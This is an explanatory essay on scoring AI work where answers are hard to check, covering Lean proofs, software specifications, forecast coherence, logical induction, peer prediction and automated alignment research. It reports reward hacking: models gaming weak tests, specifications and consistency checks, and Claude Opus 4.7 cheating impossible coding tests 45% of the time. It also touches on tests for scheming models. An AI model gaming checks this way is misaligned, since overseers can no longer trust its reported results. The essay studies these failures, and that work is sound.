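Most readers will read the paper instead of the Lean file, and the two can differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model's Lean proof used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so it was valid and established the theorem, but the original proof was still wrong.

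Bastounis and colleagues also found differences between the paper and the Lean file for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function, while the closest result in the Lean file needs five. They argue that the Lean file confirms the theorem without confirming every step of the written argument, so the paper still needs ordinary review, though they don't say it is wrong. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text, but a careful reader can still compare one paper with one Lean file.

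The same gap can appear in training. If a model writes a Lean proof and an English explanation, and only the proof earns reward, the reward does not train the model to make the explanation match the proof. Some proofs have no prose version. Tao describes Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis as enormous and available only in Lean, and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out its strategy.

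### Software that meets its specification

Proof assistants can also check software. A programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and Lean checks a proof that the program meets it for every possible input. Ordinary tests can't cover every input, and the model trained by Wen and colleagues earned rewards for faulty programs that passed the simplest tests. A proof would have covered the inputs that the tests missed, but it can't fix a bad specification.

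Suppose the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. A model trained on this specification could quickly learn to write that program, because it is very easy to prove correct. The programmer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. The new specification still allows a program that takes a year to finish, or one that sends a copy of the list to a stranger.

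Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies a related problem in ordinary software. Logic bugs occur when a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should work, and they rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. For example, a banking program might provably keep the total amount of money constant, yet let customers spend from each other's accounts. The proof wouldn't rule this out, because it covers only the rules that someone wrote down. A language model can help find the missing rules, but then the developers are relying on its judgment again.

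A proof about software also covers only a mathematical description of the program. De Moura warns that even con-leche could accept a false proof if there is a bug in the compiler that built it or in the software it runs on.

### A missing clause in Gödel's argument for God

Mathematicians rarely argue about Lean's standard axioms, but philosophers often argue about premises. In a manuscript dated 1970, Gödel gave a formal argument that a God-like being necessarily exists. He defined such a being as one that has every "positive" property, and left "positive" undefined. Among his assumptions were:

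- For every property, either the property or its negation is positive, but not both.
- If a positive property necessarily implies another property, that one is positive too.
- Necessary existence is positive.

Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave the argument to automated provers. In *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2016), they report that a prover called LEO-II found a contradiction in Gödel's original version. It comes from his definition of an essence. Gödel called a property an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property that the thing has. He didn't require the thing to have the essence itself. The contradiction then follows in four steps:

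1. Consider an impossible property, such as being different from oneself. Nothing can have it, so it's trivially true that anything with this property has every other property. By Gödel's definition, the impossible property is an essence of everything.
2. Gödel said that a thing necessarily exists if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it. Nothing can have the impossible property, so nothing can necessarily exist.
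3. Gödel's assumptions also imply that every positive property is possible. An impossible property would imply its own negation, so if it were positive, its negation would be positive too, which the first assumption rules out.
4. Necessary existence is positive, so it must be possible for something to necessarily exist. This contradicts step 2.

The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument requires a thing to have its own essence, which removes the contradiction. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo used automated provers to confirm that Scott's conclusion follows from his premises, and another program to confirm that the premises are consistent.

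A kernel would accept a proof of God's existence from either version. With the original version, it would also accept a proof that God doesn't exist, because anything follows from a contradiction. Scott's version is consistent, but its premises could still be false. Someone could deny that necessary existence is positive, or that "positive" has a clear enough meaning. The provers also confirmed philosophers' earlier objection that Scott's premises imply that everything true is necessarily true. Anyone who believes that some things could have happened differently therefore has a reason to reject at least one premise.

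### Premises that can't all be true

In population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, some of the best-known results are proofs that plausible premises conflict. Here is a simple example with four premises:

- It is an improvement to make everyone better off and also add people whose lives are worth living.
- If two populations are the same size, the one with more total well-being, shared equally, is better.
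- If one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
- A thousand people with excellent lives are better than a million or so whose lives are barely worth living.

Suppose that an excellent life has a well-being of 100, and that anything above 0 is worth living.

| Population | People and well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 |
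| B | The same 1,000 people at 101, and 1,000,000 more at 1 | 1,101,000 |
| C | 1,001,000 people at 2 | 2,002,000 |

B is better than A by the first premise, and C is better than B by the second. C is therefore better than A by the third premise. But A is better than C by the fourth.

The four premises can't all be true, but the proof doesn't show which one is false. Some philosophers reject the fourth and accept what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Others reject the first or even the third. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Gustaf Arrhenius, 2000) derives a similar conflict from weaker premises, which are harder to reject.

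Such a proof is still useful, because it shows that anyone who holds all four views must give one up. Formalizing an argument also exposes premises that people use without noticing. Someone might infer "C is better than A" from "C is better than B" and "B is better than A" without realizing that this needs a premise, but Lean wouldn't accept the step without one. Formalization can also show that an argument needs less than its author assumed. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo found that Scott's argument works with a weaker logic of necessity than the one philosophers usually used for it.

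A model could therefore earn a ground-truth reward for proving that a conclusion follows once someone adds a missing premise, or that a set of premises is contradictory, but not for choosing which of those premises to give up. The kernel would also reward proof of a contradiction between two premises that nobody holds as much as proof of one that forces philosophers to change their minds.

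## Logical consistency as a signal before the answer is known

Forecasts can contradict one another, just as premises can. If a model gives a 60% chance that two countries will sign a ceasefire by June and a 50% chance that they won't, the two forecasts can't both be right, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%. This check can be made before June, and it also works for a question about 2050. It doesn't show which forecast is wrong, though, and consistent forecasts may all be wrong.

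### Bets that can't lose

One way to measure a contradiction between forecasts is to treat them as prices and calculate how much a bettor could make for certain. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that there will be a ceasefire and a 50% chance that there won't. It must then buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there is a ceasefire and, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if there isn't. A bettor sells the model both tickets and collects $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so the bettor hands over $1.00 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens. If the forecasts had added up to 90%, the bettor would have bought both tickets instead.

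A Dutch book is a set of bets with a guaranteed profit. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a bettor can make a Dutch book against a finite set of forecasts exactly when no single assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes fits all of them. Forecasts that fit such an assignment are called coherent.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) had a computer search for the most profitable Dutch book against models' forecasts of stock returns. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in one range and a 38.33% chance that it would fall in the range just above. These add up to 78.33%, but the model gave 81.67% for the two ranges combined. A bettor could buy a third of a ticket on each range for a total of 26.11 cents and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range for 27.22 cents. The payouts always cancel,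 leaving a profit of 1.11 cents per dollar staked.

Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The researchers asked each question in a separate conversation. When they put all 14 questions about a stock into one prompt, gpt-oss-120b's contradictions almost disappeared. Irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, often made contradictions worse. The test also worked on returns two, five and ten years away, where the guaranteed profit was more than three times that for the next day's return.

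### Ten logical checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. They used 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, all with known outcomes. From these they built groups of logically related questions for ten consistency checks.

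Their measure is also a guaranteed profit, but here the bettor replaces the model's forecasts with new ones and earns the improvement in the total log score. For the forecasts of 60% and 50%, the best replacements are about 55% and 45%, which improve the total by 0.01 whether or not there is a ceasefire. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but they allow a profit of 0.057 because the log score penalizes errors near 0 and 100% more heavily.

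Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed more than half the time on the simplest check, which pairs an event with its negation.

The table lists five of the checks and shows how strongly failing each one correlated with a worse Brier score across the models tested. The last column shows whether a forecaster who always answers 50% would pass.

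| Check | Requirement | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | Always 50% passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of A and not-A add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same chance | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | The chance of A is the average of its chances with and without B, weighted by how likely each case is | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
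| Conditional | The chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |

Only the conditional check in this table predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. A version with three events did about as well on the news questions and somewhat worse on the others. Averaged over all ten checks, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. For comparison, the models' error rates on part of MMLU, a general exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Much of the relationship between consistency and accuracy may therefore exist because more capable models are better at both.

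Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship, a correlation of 0.91 between their models' rankings on coherence and on accuracy. But some of those models' pretraining data may have included the stock returns. A model that had memorized the returns would be both coherent and accurate, which would strengthen the correlation even if the model had no forecasting skill.

### Consistent and wrong

A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, even if it has no ability to predict outcomes. If developers rewarded a model only for passing that check, it could earn the maximum reward this way. Always answering 50% passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

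Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would need a consistent picture of the world to pass many different checks. But a consistent picture can be false. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, however many questions they ask.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve forecasts by removing contradictions. They asked GPT-4o mini a question and some logically related ones, then replaced its answers with the nearest consistent forecasts according to their betting measure. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks they used in the process, but it didn't reliably help on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate.

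The ceasefire example shows why the benefit can be so small. Changing the forecasts from 60% and 50% to 55% and 45% improves the two Brier scores by a total of 0.005, whether or not there is a ceasefire. If the true chance of a ceasefire is 10%, the corrected forecast of 55% is still 45 points too high.

A program calculates the consistency score from the forecasts, which leaves little room for dispute, but someone still has to decide that the questions are logically related. Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o to write many of the related questions, then used a model to check them and reject bad ones. If two questions were supposed to be opposites but had different deadlines, the score would penalize correct forecasts.

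### What outcomes add

Outcomes provide the information about the world that consistency lacks, and consistency can extend that information to questions that haven't resolved. Suppose a model gives these forecasts:

- There is a 60% chance that a test landing on Mars will succeed next year.
- If it succeeds, there is a 50% chance that people will land there by 2040.
- If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance.
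- Overall, there is a 30% chance that people will land there by 2040.

The first three forecasts imply an overall chance of 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%, so at least one of the four must change. Consistency alone can't show which, but the results of next year's test and many similar tests will be known soon. If training on those results teaches the model that such landings succeed only a third of the time, the four forecasts become consistent and the ones about 2040 can stay the same. If the results support 60%, the model must revise a forecast about 2040, long before anyone can check it.

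The outcomes still don't determine the forecasts for 2040. Chances of 80% after a success and 50% after a failure would fit an overall forecast of 68% just as well. Enforcing consistency extends what the model has learned about the test to its forecast of a human landing, but the connection between the two has to come from another source.

A reward could combine a proper score on resolved questions with a penalty for contradictions on all questions. The score would discourage a model from answering 50% every time, and the penalty would give some feedback on questions that won't resolve for a long time. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding a model for the coherence of a whole set of forecasts, which a computer can calculate exactly. Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second model search for the checks that the forecaster is most likely to fail, since a fixed list would be easier to game.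 They left open whether training for consistency would make forecasts more accurate.

### Forecasting theorems

An unproved mathematical statement is like an unresolved forecasting question, which a proof or disproof resolves. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory of how to forecast such statements, using bets against the forecaster.

Ordinary coherence is too strict for this purpose. It requires a forecaster to assign the statement "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" a probability of 100% if it is true and 0% if it is false, because the rules of arithmetic determine the digit. Yet 10% is a sensible forecast for anyone who hasn't calculated it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, notes that a bettor can make a Dutch book by knowing a single logical fact that the forecaster doesn't.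 It therefore limits how much computation the bettors can do, and requires only that no bettor can keep winning forever.

A hypothetical market opens every day and sets a price between $0 and $1 for each statement in a formal language. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, and the price is the forecast. Meanwhile, a theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved statements. For example, by day n it might have published every statement with a proof of at most n characters.

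A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell, based on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. The criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can make unbounded profit while risking a bounded amount.

To make this precise, call a way of labeling every statement true or false a plausible world on day n if it agrees with everything proved by then and with the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let Tᵢ be the trader's purchases and sales on day i, including the cash paid or received, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value of all its trades through day n if world W is the real one. The trader exploits the market if the set

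{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1 and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the prover publishes a proof, the trader loses everything it has spent in some plausible worlds. After that, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. It has exploited the market, so a logical inductor can't keep the price at 50 cents.

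A trader can also profit from statements that never resolve. Suppose it pays $5 in total for ten shares in each of two statements, and the prover then shows that at least one of them is true. The shares are now worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if nobody ever proves either statement. The criterion therefore covers consistency checks as well as proofs.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for any theorem prover and gave an algorithm for building one. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing collection of traders into one and searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders' orders must change gradually as prices change, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between.

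A logical inductor can also price statements about the market itself, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents." This statement is true if its price is below 50 cents and false otherwise, so a price well below 50 cents is too low and a price well above it is too high. A logical inductor's prices for such statements approach 50 cents.

### A distant digit of π

Suppose that on day n the market prices the statement that the 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7. The statement is short, but calculating the digit takes far too long for an efficient trader to do it that day. Assume also that no efficient method can identify digits that are more likely or less likely than usual to be a 7.

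Now suppose that on infinitely many days the price is only 5 cents. A trader could use this strategy:

1. Buy one share when the price is below 8 cents.
2. Wait until the theorem prover settles whether that digit is a 7.
3. Repeat.

In the long run, a tenth of these shares pay $1. Each share costs less than 8 cents and returns 10 cents on average, so the profit grows without limit. The trader never has more than 8 cents in unsettled shares. It may lose money early on, but its losses are bounded because the proportion of 7s approaches 10%.

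A logical inductor can't allow this, so its prices for these statements can fall below 8 cents only a finite number of times. The same argument works for 9.9 cents, and a trader who sells shares can exploit prices that stay above 10.1 cents. The price of each day's new statement therefore approaches 10 cents. Once the prover has calculated a digit, the price of the statement about it moves toward $0 or $1.

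### What the theory guarantees

Every statement's price eventually settles. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. The settled prices are also coherent, with $1 for every provable statement and $0 for every disprovable one.

A logical inductor can also learn a pattern before the proofs are found. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs. It can be proved for a single input by running the program, though each run may take much longer than the last. As n grows, the price on day n of the claim that input n gives 0, 1 or 2 approaches $1, even if that run won't finish for a million years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas before proving them. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output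 is 2" also come to add up to nearly $1 before anyone knows which is right.

The theory doesn't guarantee that prices become accurate soon enough to be useful. A market could set absurd prices for its first billion days and still be a logical inductor, because the criterion concerns only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long its price will take to come within any chosen distance of $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any statement has a proof, because an unprovable statement's price settles below $1 and would eventually miss one of the calculated deadlines. No program can decide this for every statement. The researchers say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use."

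The theory also does not settle undecidable statements, which the axioms neither prove nor disprove. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is undecidable from the standard axioms of set theory. A logical inductor using those axioms would converge to a price strictly between $0 and $1 for the hypothesis, and no proof or disproof from the axioms would ever resolve it.

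Developers could still use the basic idea to train a language model. They would ask the model for the probability that a conjecture is true, then score its forecast if someone proves or disproves the conjecture. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues mentioned the Riemann hypothesis as a conjecture with "quite a bit of evidence". Levent Alpöge proved it with AI in November 2026, so a forecaster who had given it a 90% chance in 2016 would have received a Brier score of 0.01. But the theorems about logical inductors wouldn't apply to a model trained this way, and its labels would come only from conjectures that people or AI systems had settled.

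### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Another way to score a forecast without an outcome is to compare it with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed dividing forecasters with strong records into two groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-range questions that are hard to score objectively.

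Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all answer 0 without any effort, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful research. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. Rewarding agreement therefore doesn't by itself reward careful work.

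Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by also assuming that Anna always does careful research, that Bob and Charlie know at least one forecaster does, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone expects careful researchers to reach the same answer. Under these assumptions, the only way to win is to do the research. The agreed answer will be close to the truth only if careful research leads toward the truth, and scoring forecasts against one another cannot test whether it does.

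Private information is another problem, because if Bob finds an important article that he thinks the others have missed, he does better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

The method worked well in an experiment on questions that did have answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, describes the experiment, in which 1,284 people took part in ten forecasting tasks. Those rewarded for predicting other people's forecasts were slightly less accurate than those rewarded with a proper scoring rule, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both groups were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. There is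 also evidence that agreement can help identify good forecasters. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used related methods to weight each forecaster's predictions, which made the combined forecasts more accurate across 14 sets of human forecasts.

In a second study, Karger and colleagues asked superforecasters to predict one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. The forecasters had to assume that the government adopted each policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. This avoids confusing a policy's effects with the conditions that make a government likely to adopt it. The forecasts converged, and the researchers argue that the resulting ranking of policies looks sensible in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under the policies that the government didn't adopt,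 so the study shows that the method is practical but doesn't show that its answers were right.

The assumptions are harder to defend for language models. Fifty copies of one model don't have independent chances of finding an article, and they are likely to share mistaken beliefs. If developers rewarded the copies for agreeing, the copies could also settle on an easy answer, such as 50% for every question. Models from different companies would help, but they can share mistakes too, as the three-model panel in Zhou's experiment did.

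## Questions with neither an outcome nor a proof

Consistency checks and other people's forecasts can score an answer when no outcome is available, but they can't show that it is right. For some questions, no method currently can. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people can check it. The essay is about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, but the same division works for other subjects.

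Work is easiest to check when there is a number to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, researchers have to interpret results and decide which experiments are worth doing, but they can test their ideas against observations or check them with formal methods such as mathematics. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue about a claim. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, speculation about the future and some political debates.

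The division depends on how people can check an idea, not on the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. In 1919, for example, astronomers used an eclipse to measure how far the Sun bends starlight.

A conceptual question can still have a factual answer. A forecast about 2050 will have an outcome, but people have to decide whether to act on the forecast before then.

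Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging conceptual work, because disagreements in philosophy, ethics and politics last much longer than those in the sciences. Philosophers do agree fairly often about whether a paper is good, even when they disagree about its conclusion. Developers could train a model on those verdicts, but the reward would again come from judges.

### The Earth's motion in 1543

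In 1543, Nicolaus Copernicus published the theory that the Earth travels around the Sun. If it does, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly against more distant ones over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Nobody could see any shift, and Copernicus explained that the stars were too far away.

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who made the best measurements of the sixteenth century, found no stellar parallax and concluded that the Earth stands still. Brahe could measure angles to about a sixtieth of a degree, but even the nearest star's parallax is more than 60 times smaller. Friedrich Bessel published the first convincing measurement only in 1838. A careful judge in 1590 would have had good reason to give Copernicus's theory a low score, since it predicted an effect nobody could find and its supporters already had an excuse for that.

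A forecasting question wouldn't have done much to settle whether the Earth moves. If someone had asked in 1543 whether an astronomer would measure stellar parallax by 1600, opponents of Copernicus would have said no because they thought the Earth didn't move, and supporters because they thought the stars were too distant. Both would have scored well. An outcome can favor one theory over another only if the theories lead to different forecasts of what will happen by the deadline.

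Astronomers had some of their evidence before 1838. In 1610, Galileo saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. This ruled out the ancient system, in which everything circles the Earth, but not Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. In 1729, James Bradley reported a different yearly shift in the stars, caused by the Earth's speed, but by then most astronomers already accepted that the Earth moves. The question was therefore largely conceptual when Copernicus raised it, and became an ordinary scientific one in stages.

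### Whether an AI system is conscious

Brahe and the followers of Copernicus disagreed about whether the Earth moves, but they agreed that a measured parallax would be evidence that it does. People who disagree about whether a particular AI system is conscious often don't agree on what would count as evidence.

A language model's answer to whether it has experiences is weak evidence. The model has learned from the writing of many people who describe their experiences, so it can produce such descriptions whether or not it has any. Developers can also train it to say that it has experiences or that it doesn't.

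Looking inside a system helps determine whether it is conscious only if researchers already know what to look for. According to global workspace theory, consciousness depends on making information available to many specialized processes at once. According to integrated information theory, it depends on the physical structure of the machine, so the same program might be conscious on one kind of computer and not on another. Researchers could check a system for either feature, but finding it wouldn't settle whether it is enough for consciousness.

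Researchers test theories of consciousness on people by, for example, flashing an image for a fraction of a second and asking whether the person saw it. They can use the answer because they assume the person is conscious, but that assumption is in dispute for an AI system. A formal proof wouldn't settle the dispute either, because it could show only that the system is conscious if a certain theory is true, just as Gödel's argument depends on its premises.

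Some discovery may eventually settle questions about consciousness, as better telescopes helped settle whether the Earth moves, but nobody can yet say what it would be. People may have to decide how to treat digital minds before then. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that people might hand the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or fail to treat conscious ones with the seriousness they deserve.

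### Mistakes that reviewers share

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that training on the judgments of the best experts developers can find would produce convincing work with systematic errors that nobody notices. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more alignment research, and developers use the results to decide whether the next, more capable agent is safe to use. They assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the work.

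Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and fuzzy if it doesn't. Many fuzzy tasks still yield good training data. For example, it is hard to specify exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognize buses reliably. The difficult tasks are those on which people make systematic errors. One possible example is deciding what an experiment on a weak, safe model implies about a much more capable one.

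If reviewers consistently overlook a certain kind of mistake, training on their approval will remove the mistakes they notice and leave mostly the ones they miss. Wen and colleagues saw something like this when their trained model's wrong answers became more convincing, but they could detect the problem because they had an answer key.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent writes a test of whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the file `scheming_test.py`. The name could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer used to human work might not think to check for this.

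Most nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, which Bowkis and colleagues use as an example of unreliable expert judgment. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 changed their minds. Physicists corrected their mistake because it eventually conflicted with observations. In alignment, such an observation might not come until people have already deployed a dangerous system, and in philosophy it may never come.

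Even a set of correct studies can lead to an overconfident conclusion. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that an agent is dangerous, then reads ten reassuring studies, each of which would halve the odds if it were independent of the others. The odds fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 1,024, or a chance of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten studies rely on one assumption about how such agents work, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false and the studies are worthless. The chance that the agent is dangerous is then

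0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

This is about 50 times higher, although nobody made a mistake in any of the ten studies.

Bowkis and colleagues make a good case that such errors would be hard to find, but it is harder to know how common they would be. Their evidence about current models necessarily comes from tasks that someone could check. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Nobody can directly count the mistakes that everyone has missed, so the claim that research *will* contain them is an inference. For the same reason, a review that finds no mistakes isn't much reassurance.

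Forethought has a similar worry about tools that help people think. It asks what makes an explanation of a concept clarifying rather than just satisfying, and thinks people are bad at telling the difference at the time. Suppose someone asks whether a perfect copy of a person would be the same person. A model might reply that "same" can mean either "exactly alike" or "one and the same thing", and that the puzzle comes from mixing up the two. The distinction is real and the reader may feel relieved, but it doesn't tell a person about to step into a copying machine whether they will survive.

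Forethought distinguishes two ways this could turn out. If developers can't tell good explanations from bad ones, their tools may just stop improving, which would be disappointing but fairly safe. More dangerously, the tools may become very good at producing explanations that people accept, and people may rely on the tools for important decisions.

### Whether philosophy has a method

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currency, doubts that anyone knows what a good judge of philosophy should look for. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (Dai, 2023) describes how an interest in science led Dai to ask why science works, then where probability theory comes from, and then where the theory of rational decisions comes from. The last question led to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it advances. Dai reports making little progress on it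 and finding almost nobody else working on it.

Dai thinks people understand fairly well why science works, but have no comparable account of philosophy. Some people seem able to answer confusing questions but cannot explain how. Dai would therefore be surprised if methods that make AI better at science worked equally well for philosophy.

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, has suggested to Dai that people good at cryptography and people good at philosophy may share the same intelligence and careful thinking. Dai replied that cryptographers are intelligent and careful, and many are better than Dai at technical work, but most aren't particularly good philosophers. Dai's observation is weak evidence, because many cryptographers may never have tried philosophy, and deciding who is a good philosopher requires the judgment whose reliability is in doubt.

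A commenter on Dai's post argued that people reason badly over long chains of abstract steps, so good philosophy needs regular contact with reality. The commenter had found starting a company more useful than thinking in isolation. When Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, the commenter mentioned practical decisions and their own values. Failure could teach someone about both, but it is harder to see how a company's success or failure could show whether an AI system is conscious.

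The commenter also suggested that there may be no correct way to do philosophy. Dai accepts this possibility but compares philosophy to mathematics before the invention of logic, when it might have seemed that a proof was good only because people found it convincing. Logicians later found rules that explained why some convincing proofs were valid and others weren't, and Lean now checks proofs by applying such rules, whether or not anyone finds the proofs convincing. Philosophy may have similar rules, and if someone finds them, a program might one day check philosophical arguments. Until then, developers can't use those rules to train a model.

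### Testing the judges

Carlsmith agrees that conceptual research is the hardest kind to automate safely, but thinks that research people can check could make it much easier. Developers can build an AI that does physics without first solving much physics. Similarly, they might rely mainly on experiments to build an AI that does good conceptual research. These experiments would study how models learn, how to detect their mistakes and how to help people judge their work. AI systems could run a great many such experiments, and people could check the results.

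One of Carlsmith's proposed experiments uses string theory, a branch of physics that few people can evaluate. Researchers would keep recent results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reach the same results. In another, they would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether those people catch them with AI help. The second experiment works even if philosophers disagree about the conclusion, because the researchers know where they put the mistakes.

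Planting mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch could show that one way of helping judges works better than another. But people can plant only mistakes that they already understand. Reviewers who catch 90% of the planted mistakes might still miss every mistake that they share with the researchers, much as physicists once shared a mistaken belief in the aether.

Developers can also examine the model that gave the answer. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a suspect's detailed alibi partly because few people could invent such a consistent story. The same story from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. If researchers could see what a model was trying to do, they might trust an answer that they couldn't evaluate themselves. Knowing the model's aims would guard against deception, but a model sincerely trying to get philosophy right could still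 get it wrong.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Bowkis and colleagues also propose using tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, and research problems whose answers appeared after a model's training. They are less confident than Carlsmith that the results would apply where nobody is an expert. For example, dividing a hard question into parts helps only if people judge the parts more reliably, and experts may still disagree about some parts.

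In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes a way for AI systems to surpass the best human judges. Philosophers would grade the systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would improve them until they were somewhat better than the philosophers. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on good philosophy usually being easier to recognize than to produce. For example, someone may recognize a great book of ethics that they couldn't have written.

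That is plausible for one step, but each generation could pass on its blind spots to the next. Forethought asks how to ensure that subtle errors in the first judges shrink rather than grow. In a Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubts that repeated self-evaluation works as well as the plan needs. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best possible follower of Kant might reason exactly as well as the best possible utilitarian. Grades for reasoning would then rise with every generation without favoring either view.

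### Rules that work where answers are known

Shulman is more optimistic, expecting AI to make cross-examination, consistency tests and forecasting so cheap that people could apply them to almost any question. Shulman's fullest explanation of how this would extend to philosophy is in a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, titled *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). The plan goes like this:

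1. Write down rules of reasoning in ordinary language. One might be to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. Another might be to ask whether you would accept the same argument if it helped the other political side.
2. Have AI systems follow different sets of rules, and see which set gives the best answers to questions whose answers are known.
3. Prefer a short set, so that nobody can hide the answers in the rules.
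4. Reward an AI for getting false claims past the rules, and improve the rules until it fails while an honest AI still succeeds.
5. Use the surviving rules on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Shulman's best evidence that a single rule can make a large difference comes from science. Only about half the studies in some prestigious journals give the same result when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, and Shulman says these studies hold up about as well as their statistics imply.

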